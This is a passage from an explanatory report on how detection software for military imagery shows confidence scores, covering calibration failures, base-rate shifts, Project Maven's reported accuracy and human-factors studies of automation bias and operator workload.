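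The radar work also bears on whether a unit in the field, where nobody knows which boxes are right, can estimate the detector's current precision by averaging its scores. The average is a reliable estimate only if the scores are well calibrated. If a new environment makes the detector overconfident, the average can stay high while precision falls. Counting the scores above a suitable limit is less sensitive to extreme values, but the resulting estimate can also be badly wrong when the relationship between scores and errors changes.

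A detector can have well-calibrated scores and still perform badly. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two earlier studies of road images. In one, a detector trained on one collection and tested on another failed mostly by missing objects. In the other, isotonic regression improved the scores in artificial fog, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. An operator who saw the corrected scores would know how far to trust each box, but not how many vehicles the detector had missed.

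Unfamiliar objects are a harder problem for recalibration. Suppose the combine harvester from the previous section scores 0.90 as a launcher. The new formula converts that score to the same value as a real launcher's 0.90, and if the images used for recalibration contained no harvesters, that value doesn't account for them.

Deliberate deception also undermines calibration. Calibration measures how often a detector errs at a given score when nobody is trying to fool it, but an enemy can cause errors with camouflage, decoys or interference. The one-in-twenty error rate implied by a score of 0.95 can't be assumed for a decoy that somebody built to look convincing. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar systems, lists jamming and images manipulated to fool the software among the things a system should withstand, and good calibration on ordinary test images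 doesn't show that it can.

### Missed objects have no score

A detector draws no box around a vehicle it misses, so it gives that vehicle no confidence score. Küppers and colleagues explain that they can't calibrate against recall for this reason.

If ten boxes have calibrated scores that add up to 8, about eight of them are correct. The scores don't measure how many vehicles the detector missed, so the scene could contain eight vehicles or eighty. A detector with perfectly calibrated scores can miss most of the vehicles in a scene, and its display may still look reassuring because nearly all of the few boxes it shows are correct.

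Operators would often like to know the probability that a field or a stretch of road is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that ordinary detectors do not predict this probability, so developers have nothing to recalibrate. The researchers tried using confidence scores instead. For regions of one fixed size, the calibration error was 0.99 before correction, 0.54 after temperature scaling and 0.002 after Platt scaling. When they applied the same correction to regions of other sizes, performance fell back to about the uncorrected level.

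The size of a region matters because each pixel adds a small chance of error. If each pixel has a 99.9% chance of being empty and the pixels are independent, a region of 1,000 pixels has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of being completely empty, and a region of 10,000 pixels has almost no chance. These figures are far too low for most empty fields because real pixels are not independent, since one vehicle covers many of them. A useful estimate therefore has to treat the region as a whole.

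### When false candidates become more common

A score can also become wrong even if the detector works exactly as before. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on images with equal numbers of true candidates (real vehicles) and false ones (rocks, sheds and other objects that might be mistaken for vehicles). The unit then uses it where false candidates are 20 times as common.

| | True candidates | False candidates | True ones scoring about 0.90 | False ones scoring about 0.90 | Share correct |
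|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Field | 1,000 | 20,000 | 90 | 200 | 31% |

The same result follows from odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of true to false candidates / old ratio)

A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 0.90/0.10, or 9 to 1. Dividing by 20 gives odds of 0.45 to 1, which is a probability of 0.45/1.45, or 31%. By the same formula, a detection scored 0.60 would be right only 7% of the time, and one scored 0.99 would be right 83% of the time. To be 90% sure in the field, the operator would need a score of about 0.994, which a display with two decimal places would round to 0.99.

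The calculation assumes that real vehicles and false candidates are each as likely to score 0.90 as they were in the calibration images. The share of correct boxes at 0.90 will fall much less than calculated if the additional false candidates are plain rocks that rarely score above 0.20, and could fall further if they are harvesters that look like launchers.

When the assumption holds and somebody knows the new ratio, the correction is easy. The software subtracts log(20), about 3.0, from every raw score. A score of 0.90 has a raw score of 2.2, so the result is −0.8, which the sigmoid turns into 0.31. Platt scaling can make this correction through its constant b, but temperature scaling can't, because no value of T moves a score from above 0.50 to below it.

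The ratio of correct to incorrect detections is hard to find out. It differs between a desert and a scrapyard, and can change within one flight. Küppers and colleagues assume for simplicity that correct and incorrect detections are equally common when they derive their method. Fitting the formula to real data can correct for the ratio in those data, but not for a later change. Somebody therefore has to check a sample of boxes in each new area, including false ones, before operators can trust the scores there.

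### The Air Force test of 2021

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* is the best-known report of a military detector with misleading confidence (listed in Air Force Magazine's news digest of 13 December 2021). Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, was the source, and he described a then-recent test of an experimental target-recognition program.

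The program at first performed well at finding one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. The testers then had it search for several missiles using a second sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said that the program was now accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but that its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

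If the 90% was the average score, the gap was 65 percentage points, about five times the uncorrected error that Kuzucu and colleagues measured on ordinary photographs. But the 90% could also mean that the program rated nine out of ten of its answers as confident. Simpson's 25% is approximate, and it is unclear from the article whether it was the share of boxes that were correct or the share of missiles found. His account shows that the program was badly overconfident, but not how large its calibration error was.

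A change in base rate probably does not explain the failure. For detections with a calibrated score of 0.90 to be right only 25% of the time, the odds of being right would have to fall from 9 to 1 to 1 to 3, so false candidates would have to become 27 times as common relative to real missiles. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together. A missile has a different outline from above, so the detector probably scored missiles differently than it had before. The account doesn't show which change did the most harm.

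Defense One also reports that such failures are hard to prevent because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, which developers of self-driving cars can photograph from every angle. Most of the missile pictures may come from a single kind of sensor. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images, which add the missing angles but can introduce a domain shift of their own if they differ from what the sensor records.

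### Reported accuracy of Maven

The public figures for Project Maven, the US military's best-known programme for detecting objects in imagery, are about accuracy, not confidence. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that, a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy.

In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven could do so about 60% of the time, and 30% or less in snow. The earlier report's 80% covered other kinds of object under different conditions, so the lower figure does not show that Maven became worse. The drop in snow is more informative because the system and the kind of target were the same.

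These percentages can't be compared directly with the scores on an operator's screen. If the 60% is a form of recall, meaning the share of tanks that Maven found and named correctly, the scores on those tanks could still be well calibrated. If it is the share of "tank" labels that were correct, a calibrated detector's average score for those labels would have to fall by about half in snow. A detector whose scores stayed the same would be overconfident by 30 percentage points or more.

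More recent statements are less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, writes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the system tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". In a 2026 Carnegie Endowment podcast, the host Jon Bateman complained that the US government would not tell the public how the AI systems it was using in the war with Iran work, or whether they work at all. Maven may therefore be more or less accurate now than the 2024 figures indicate, but they remain the most detailed public account of how its accuracy changes with the weather.

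## What do operators do with a displayed confidence score?

People agree with the machine more when its confidence score is high and less when it is low, but this doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Scores seem to help most when people use them to decide where to look, or when the score changes with conditions that people can't easily judge for themselves. They help less when people have to combine a score with their own impression of a single object. In one Army experiment, an estimate of identity made soldiers less careful about answering "enemy".

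### Why operators ask for a number

In *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (1998), Riegler, Stewart and colleagues questioned four operators of the E-8C, a US radar surveillance aircraft, after demonstration flights. The operators had tried software that drew coloured boxes around mobile missile launchers, with labels such as "TEL UP" for a launcher with its missile raised. The software showed its probability for each object only in a separate, optional window.

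All four operators in the study by Riegler and colleagues gave confidence levels the top rating for importance, and three asked for a simple number beside the mark. One of them thought the number would be necessary for targeting decisions. The researchers did not measure whether the numbers led to better decisions.

Asking for confidence scores makes sense when an operator can't check every box. Suppose ten boxes are on the screen, five with a score of 0.95 and five with 0.55, and the scores are calibrated. On average, 2.5 of the boxes are false. The operator has time to examine five boxes closely, and a close look always reveals whether a box is false.

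| Boxes examined | False boxes removed | False boxes left |
|---|---|---|
| Five at random, because no scores are shown | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The five that score 0.55 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

When an operator uses scores only to choose which boxes to check first, the exact values don't matter as long as boxes with lower scores are wrong more often. Even an overconfident detector can therefore put the boxes in a useful order. Calibration matters if the operator uses the score to decide that a box needs no check at all. The false boxes left unchecked would then be those with high scores, and a good decoy would be among them.

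### Confidence that changes with the conditions

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time can't tell which of its answers to doubt. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether continually updated confidence would help. Their aid was a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also received updates on its current confidence.

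The pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

This is some of the best evidence for showing confidence, because the participants were experts and the study measured a dangerous outcome. But the task differs from target detection. The pilots monitored the confidence of one aid dealing with one problem, while an image analyst may have dozens of scores on the screen. The pilots could also see from the aircraft's behaviour whether their response was working, whereas an analyst may never learn whether "truck 0.80" was a truck.

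Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested a display closer to a military one, from an aid that identified people in simulated combat. They showed the aid's reliability as a pie chart or a random mesh, either combined with the identity or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were combined. They also told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in a second experiment, which used still scenes, this advantage appeared only when the aid was less reliable.

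### When the score becomes part of the answer

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look for enemy targets in simulated radar images. Each image contained ten objects and stayed on the screen for one second. An automated aid then gave a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75% that a target was present, shown as a number on a coloured bar. The scores were calibrated, so 75% of the images scored 75% contained a target, and likewise for the other two scores.

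The table shows the results for the clearer images. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Score shown | "Target" answers | False-alarm rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 70% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 62% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 70% |

The false-alarm rate was 36% without the aid. Spain and Bliss consider the rise to 63% a drawback of showing confidence, and compare it to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

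However, people should say "target" more readily when a target is more likely. A student who always answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25% would have been right on 75% of those images, slightly more often than the students were. By that standard, the students gave the score too little weight. The same strategy would be reckless if a false report could lead to an attack on civilians, because every empty image with a score of 75% would produce a false report.

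The image was gone by the time the advice appeared, so the students couldn't use the score to decide where to look again. The experiment therefore doesn't test that use, which is the best reason for showing scores.

Spain and Bliss found that the effect of a confidence score can depend on what people believe about the software. They told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. With poor images and a score of 50%, the false-alarm rate was 68% for the "advanced" aid and 58% for the "obsolete" one. With clear images, the description made no reliable difference. A sales presentation or an enthusiastic instructor could similarly affect how operators read a score, especially when they can't see the object well.

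### How far people fall short of the best possible use

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people with mathematical models of how an operator and an aid could work together. Participants judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, with a split of only 52 to 48, and were assisted by an aid that was right 93% of the time. In two experiments the aid showed both its answer and how strong its evidence was, and in another it gave only its answer.

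If the operator and the aid make independent errors, the highest sensitivity they can reach together is:

best d′ = √(d′ₒ² + d′ₐ²)

Here d′ₒ is the operator's sensitivity and d′ₐ is the aid's. To reach this level, the operator has to know how strong the aid's evidence is in each case and give more weight to whichever is more sensitive, the operator or the aid.

The table below applies several of the models to an invented operator who is right 80% of the time when working alone and has an aid that is right 93% of the time. The example has equal numbers of targets and non-targets, and no bias towards either answer.

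| What the operator does | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 80.0% |
| Flips a coin whenever the two disagree | 86.5% |
| Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, chosen at random | 92.1% |
| Always follows the aid | 93.0% |
| Makes the best use of the aid's yes-or-no answer | 93.9% |
| Makes the best use of the aid's graded evidence | 95.5% |

Operators make the best use of a yes-or-no answer when they adjust their criterion for reporting a target in response to it, as with the biased marks in Reiner and colleagues' experiment, but still overrule the aid when the image is very clear.

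In this example, a perfect user gains only 1.6 percentage points from the graded evidence, while someone who settles disagreements at random loses far more than that. The gain could be smaller in practice, because an operator and a detector looking at the same poor image tend to make some of the same errors.

Bartlett and McCarley tested seven models, and their participants came closest to the two least efficient. The participants did about equally well with graded and yes-or-no cues. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (2019), the same researchers tried to improve people's use of an aid by changing the format of its cues, but the format had no effect on how much people depended on the aid.

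People searching X-ray images of bags for knives also made poor use of an aid that was right 93% of the time, according to *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) reports that people used an aid much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's judgments, even though the aid stated its certainty every time.

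People seem to come closer to the best possible use of an aid when the aid is poor. Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, and the two better aids improved people's judgments. Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), explains that people came closer to the best use of worse aids only because the best use of a very poor aid is to ignore it. For the operator in the table, perfect use of a 60% aid would raise accuracy only from 80% to 81%.

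These experiments suggest that people rely too little on good aids. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* used a more military task and seems at first to show the opposite. In it, 91 students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of Fort Sill, a US Army base. The aid showed no confidence scores and was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level of accuracy, over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, averaging 27% against 13%.

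The two findings may be compatible. Suppose people accept 27% of an aid's wrong answers and reject 13% of its right ones, whatever its reliability. If the aid is right 90% of the time, over-reliance causes errors in 0.10 × 0.27 = 2.7% of cases, and under-reliance in 0.90 × 0.13 = 11.7%. If it is right 60% of the time, the figures are 10.8% and 7.8%. People can therefore be too willing to accept a good aid's errors and still make more errors by rejecting its correct answers.

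### Scores that show where to look

The dot experiments gave people a single image to judge, with nothing to search for and no choice of what to check first. Graded marks have looked more useful in search tasks. Bartlett and McCarley review a 2002 experiment by St. John and Manes in which an aid ranked possible target locations on a five-level scale. People did better with the ranking than with marks that were either present or absent. The review also cites an experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which alarms with four levels of urgency worked better than simple ones, and two later studies that found no such benefit.

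Gardony and colleagues cite Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) for evidence that showing the strength of a detector's signal can reduce attentional tunnelling. One possible reason is that a mix of faint and strong marks reminds people that some detections are less certain than others, while identical boxes can make everything outside them look empty. Kneusel and Mozer's satellite-image experiments are consistent with this, since people found slightly more restaurants with graded tints than with boxes.

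Gastelum (2020), a study at Sandia National Laboratories, shows where a confidence score might help most. People searched for a perfectly formed letter T with help from a simulated detector, which could be right, miss the T, mark something else, or make both errors at once.

| Simulated detector's output | Accuracy: without / with aid | Time: without / with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the T | 74% / over 90% | 4.3 s / under 2.9 s |
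| Misses the T and usually shows no mark | 74% / 75% | About the same |
| Marks something when there is no T | About the same | 5.9 s / 6.2 s |
| Misses the T and marks something else | 71% / 68% | 4.3 s / 4.9 s |

Only the last kind of error made people less accurate than they were without the aid. The drop is small, and Gastelum gives no statistical test for it, but it is plausible that a wrong mark gives people a reason to stop searching while the real target is still somewhere else. A low score on that mark might keep them looking. This experiment doesn't show whether it would, because the marks had no probabilities, which the Sandia team planned to add in later work.

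The team also compared ways of presenting the detector's output. Boxes, heat maps and shaded outlines on the image generally helped more than a histogram or a sentence beside it, such as "The target is in the top left quadrant". People had to look away from the image to use these, then find the right place again. A list of confidence scores in a separate panel, like the optional window on the E-8C, would probably have the same disadvantage.

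### An estimate above an approaching figure

Gardony and colleagues' 2024 friend-or-foe experiment is the closest of these studies to a combat display. Its main result, covered earlier with the evidence on labels, was that soldiers who saw an estimate of identity were wrong much more often when they called a distant figure an enemy, even if its camouflage was clear. The details of the display help explain why.

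The bar filled in proportion to the estimate, while the row of dots rounded it to the nearest tenth, so 75% became eight dots and 33% became three. The software updated the estimate ten times a second, with random variation that shrank as the figure approached. Gardony and colleagues based this on hypothetical outcome plots, animated charts that show uncertainty by flicking through possible values. In other research, people judged the spread of possible outcomes better from these plots than from error bars.

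A bar that jumps between 40% and 90% "enemy" is meant to show the viewer that the software is unsure. Noticing this takes some time, and the soldiers answered quickly, so one who glanced at the bar just as it reached 90% could easily have taken it for a confident "enemy". The experiment did not test a steady estimate, so this is only a possible explanation.

Errors depended much more on what soldiers could see than on the display. Soldiers were wrong about 27% of the time with unmixed camouflage and 48% with the most ambiguous mixture. They were wrong 40% of the time when the figure started at 75 metres and 30% when it started at 50 metres.

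With clear camouflage at 75 metres, 38% of the soldiers' "friendly" answers were wrong with a plain box, 39% with the bar and 37% with the dots. That share should have fallen if the estimates had just made soldiers readier to act against real enemies. The soldiers seem to have become less cautious about answering "enemy" without becoming more accurate.

The 39% error rate for "enemy" answers with the bar is probably correct, although it falls outside its published range (1% to 22%). In the same table, the difference between wrong "enemy" and wrong "friendly" answers in that condition is zero, which fits a rate of 39% for both. The range also appears in the row for a plain box at 50 metres, so it is probably a copying mistake.

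It is also unclear whether the estimates saved time. Gardony and colleagues did not analyze response times because a programming error had added a variable delay of about one second to those for distant figures.

### Numbers, words, colours and dots

A calibrated score of 0.75 could appear on the screen in several ways:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "Truck 75%" |
| Words | "Probably a truck" |
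| Coloured band | An amber box for scores from 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Frequency | "15 of 20 similar detections were trucks" |
| Graded highlight | A glow of medium brightness |

A percentage takes up little space, operators can pass it on by radio, and the E-8C operators wanted one. But it looks like a measured probability even when nobody has checked the detector's calibration. Showing two decimal places makes this worse, because the difference between 0.81 and 0.84 rarely means anything.

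Words avoid false precision but are vague. In the 1950s, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent found that colleagues who had agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Intelligence agencies have since published scales that tie each phrase to a range of percentages. A display could use such a scale, though operators would have to remember it under pressure.

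Coloured bands are quick to read and often precise enough. In the example of the ten boxes, the operator could identify the five to examine from two colours just as well as from the numbers. But bands hide differences within them and exaggerate differences at their edges, so 0.79 and 0.81 look different while 0.81 and 0.99 look the same.

The colours used to show confidence can also cause trouble. In Spain and Bliss's experiment, red meant high confidence. The guidelines in Riegler and colleagues' report use red for information that needs immediate attention, and on military maps a red frame means "hostile". An operator used to those maps could take a red box around a truck to mean an enemy truck, when it means only that the label "truck" has a high confidence score. Red text was also harder to read on the grey radar images than green, yellow or white. The report recommends one colour scheme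 for all workstations and a different box shape for each level, so that the meaning doesn't depend on colour alone.

Gardony and colleagues cite research in which frequencies such as "1 out of 10" conveyed uncertainty better than percentages, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. They therefore expected the ten dots to work best, but the dots did not clearly reduce errors compared with the bar or with no estimate. A frequency is also a claim about past results, so turning an uncalibrated 0.75 into "15 of 20" would invent a record.

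Graded highlights have the best support for searching still images, but it is hard to read an exact value from them. An operator can see that one glow is brighter than another without knowing whether it means 60% or 80%. Gardony and colleagues mention a 2012 study by MacEachren and colleagues in which people found fuzziness the most intuitive sign of uncertainty and transparency the least intuitive of six. But a fuzzy or faded box is harder to see, and the objects the detector is unsure about are often the ones an operator most needs to examine. A sharp box with a separate sign of confidence is easier to see but adds clutter.

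None of the experiments compared all five formats on the same military task. On present evidence, format probably matters less than whether the scores are accurate and whether the operator has time to act on them.

### Showing how reliable the detector is in present conditions

The detector generates its own confidence score, so the score can stay high when the detector is failing. A display could instead show how often the detector has been right in similar conditions. This could be useful in snow, for example, where Maven's accuracy reportedly dropped.

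The display would have to state exactly what its figure measures. Suppose a detector examines 100 places, 10 of which contain trucks, and marks 9 trucks and 9 rocks. It classifies 90 of the 100 places correctly and finds 90% of the trucks, but only half of its marks are on trucks. "Reliability 90%" would be true in two senses and still mislead an operator who wants to know whether to believe a mark. That operator would need a label such as "In similar images, 9 of 18 marks were trucks."

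The figure must also be based on enough similar images. If someone has checked 40 detections in snow and found 12 correct, the measured reliability is 30%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Narrowing the conditions to snow, a steep viewing angle and one type of vehicle makes the figure more relevant but leaves fewer cases to calculate it from.

Software can try to get around this by learning which conditions go with errors. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, describe a system called Cognitive Shadow, which learns from experts' past decisions and recommends how to classify a new case. A recently added second model looks for patterns in the first model's errors and uses them to predict how reliable the first model will be in a given situation. A similar model for a target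 detector could take weather, viewing angle and object size as inputs, and learn that "tank" labels are often wrong on small objects in snow.

There is no evidence yet on whether such predictions help the people who see them. Schulze and colleagues have so far only tested people doing the task without the software's advice. The 35 participants, most of them students, classified 30 ships in each 12-minute scenario as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting warning signs. They were right about 81% of the time, and when they were wrong, they usually chose a less threatening category. Depending on the scenario, they recognised 60% to 75% of the suspect ships, but 90% to 96% of the ships they called suspect were correctly classified.

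In the next phase, participants will receive the software's recommendation, and in the phase after that they will also see a confidence value. Comparing the two phases should help separate the effect of the advice from that of the confidence value. The task is useful for this because the participants are cautious. Good advice could help them recognise more of the suspect ships, but a misleading confidence value could make them call more friendly ships suspect, as the estimates seem to have done with Gardony and colleagues' soldiers.

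A model that predicts reliability can learn only from cases in which someone found out what the object really was. Its training data contain no examples of a new decoy or a type of vehicle that nobody has checked. Its prediction can be wrong for the same reasons as the detector's score.

Even an accurate warning can lead operators to miss real targets. When Setter and colleagues told expert radar analysts that only a third of the boxes were right, the analysts found fewer of the real targets than they did without boxes. Operators who see "30% reliable in snow" may similarly become more reluctant to report real tanks. Turning the boxes off in such conditions may be better than leaving them on with a warning. An experiment could test this by showing the same operators the same snowy images with no boxes and with boxes plus a warning.

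## Does the display reduce workload, and what happens when the pace rises?

Marks save the operator some searching but add checking. One operator can check a few dozen marks an hour and still have time for other work, but can't properly check several hundred. The evidence that target displays reduce workload is thin, and a low workload rating can also mean that the operator has stopped checking.

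### A time budget for checking marks

Without an aid, the operator's main job is to find objects. With one, the operator has to check each mark, decide what to do when the mark and the image disagree, and keep looking for vehicles that have no mark. The last job is the easiest to neglect because nothing on the screen prompts it.

Boxes can add more work than they save. At the most cluttered site in See and colleagues' radar study, volunteers took longer to answer correctly when every box was false than when there were no boxes.

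Suppose that a check takes 20 seconds. Checking 60 marks an hour then takes 20 minutes, and checking 300 would take 100 minutes. Delays begin well before the hour is full, because marks tend to arrive in bursts. If they arrive at random and every check takes the same time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a mark:

average wait = ρs / [2(1 − ρ)]

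Here s is the time per check and ρ is the share of the hour that checking takes up.

| Marks per hour | Checking time per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 min | 5 s |
| 120 | 40 min | 20 s |
| 150 | 50 min | 50 s |
| 170 | 57 min | 170 s |
| 300 | 100 min | Keeps growing |

Going from 150 to 170 marks adds less than 7 minutes of work but more than triples the wait. A vehicle can drive a long way in 170 seconds. In the third and fourth rows, the operator also has almost no time left to search for missed vehicles.

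At 300 marks an hour, one operator can't give every mark the full 20-second check, so operators have to shorten the checks, share them or skip some. An operator who only checks marks has 12 seconds for each, and one who also spends 20 minutes of each hour searching unmarked ground has 8 seconds. Two operators sharing the full checks would need 50 minutes each. One operator doing full checks for the whole hour would check 180 marks and leave 120. If a third of all marks are false, as in the first section's example with a threshold of 0.5, about 40 false marks would go unchecked. Checking the lowest-scoring marks first would reduce that number, provided that lower-scoring marks are false more often.

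Raising the threshold would also shorten the queue, but it would leave more vehicles unmarked. The operator would then need some of the saved time to look for them. A commander may prefer to have the operator use that time to review more imagery. That would let the unit cover more ground, but the operator would be as busy as before.

### What pilots and radar operators reported

*Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) describes a 1993 US Air Force trial of an automatic target recogniser in the targeting pod of an F-16 fighter. The pod's magnified view was only 1.67 degrees wide, or about 290 metres at a range of 10 kilometres, and crews compared it to looking through a soda straw. Searching with it was hard work, so the pod was a promising place for an aid.

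On each of 29 flights, the pilot made two passes over a group of ground targets with the recogniser and two without, simulating as many missile launches as possible. The researchers counted correct and incorrect target designations and recorded the range of each. Pilots also rated their workload on a standard scale that covers time pressure, mental effort and stress. The Defense Department classified the results. Turner says they showed only trends, because the researchers had too few trials and too little control.

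Even the full results would give little indication of how much work remains for a pilot who has to decide whether each recommendation is right, because the researchers had told pilots to follow the recogniser's recommendations explicitly. The recogniser selected targets in order of confidence and waited for the pilot to choose "launch" or "disregard", and the pilot's job was to launch. A low workload rating under those instructions would show only how much effort the search had taken.

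Turner then had 12 people look, without any aid, for targets in infrared video from the flights. They did worse as the range increased, and the decline was steeper in humid air. In the flights, the recogniser had seemed to do well at those long ranges. The aid may therefore save the most work at the ranges where the pilot is least able to check it.

The four E-8C radar aircraft operators described in the previous section rated their workload as somewhat lower or unchanged with target marks, and their situational awareness as better. They reported no extra eye strain. These are the opinions of four people after demonstration flights, so they show little more than that the marks were tolerable.

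Users notice when an aid is poor. In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, participants rated the tactical value of a simulated recogniser while the researchers varied its detection accuracy and false alarms. Both affected the ratings, and participants saw little value in the recogniser below a certain level of performance.

But workload ratings can fail to reflect important differences in performance. In Monfort and colleagues' tank experiment, participants felt more drained with missing marks than with false ones, although false marks harmed performance much more. A unit that chose the less tiring of those two aids could have ended up with the one that did more harm to performance.

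### False marks accepted and missing marks overlooked

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, such as a "tank" label on a tractor. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an operator overlooks a tank that has no box. Time pressure makes both more likely, because an operator can keep up by skipping the work of checking marks and searching unmarked ground.

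A more accurate aid can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more accurate aid may still lead to fewer wrong final answers. If an aid is wrong 20% of the time and the operator catches 80% of its errors, 4% of the final answers are wrong. If another aid is wrong 2% of the time and the operator catches only half of its errors, 1% are wrong. This advantage may not last if the better aid meets conditions in which it fails more often.

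People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. In 2003, the opposite error, trusting automation too much, contributed to two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system that identified aircraft and partly to the established practice of relying on its automatic settings.

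### Who changes an answer on a machine's advice?

Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some features were partly or completely hidden.

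After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. Confidence was stated as a description of the adviser rather than as a number for each aircraft. In some rounds, participants read that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, and in others that it was still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, regardless of the description.

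Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The table shows how this varied when the advice came from an algorithm. The figures for AI background are estimates from a statistical model. AI background combines people's knowledge of AI, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it.

| Participants | Changed their answer |
|---|---|
| Least AI background | 20% |
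| Middling AI background | 25% |
| Most AI background | 16% |
| No practice answers right | Over 25% |
| All practice answers right | 18% |

People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Harder rounds raised the rate of deference by about 3.5 percentage points. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by less than 2 points overall, but by about 4 among people with perfect practice scores. Horowitz and Kahn also conclude that people who trusted AI more deferred more, but the coefficients in their regression table are negative, so this finding is less clear.

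A changed answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone that close to guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one described as well tested. The 23% therefore measures how often people deferred, whether or not they should have.

Kahn and colleagues come closer to measuring the errors. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. In those where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and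 18%.

The cadets also got more practice answers right than the civilians (77% compared with 52%) and knew more about AI. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for both. Military training may explain the rest, but so may the three years between the surveys or other differences between the groups.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5%) as for one described as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the adviser described as well tested was not designed to be right more often, so the cadets were responding to an unsupported claim, even though trusting a better-tested adviser is sensible in general. Operators could respond the same way to a supplier's claims about a detector.

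The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably isn't strong evidence of algorithm aversion. The calculation uses 1,592 rounds for the comparison group and 516 for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change.

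In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. On a target display, the detector's box is usually there from the start, so the operator has no first answer to defend. Participants also judged only ten aircraft, so the results can't show what happens after hours of work or when the number of marks rises fivefold. Neither experiment measured errors of omission.

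### Maven at 5,000 targets a day

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Project Maven, describes a rise of that size. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), a summary of a television programme in which she appeared, reports that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures are for the system's capacity, not the number of targets that people checked or that forces attacked, and the summary does not define "process".

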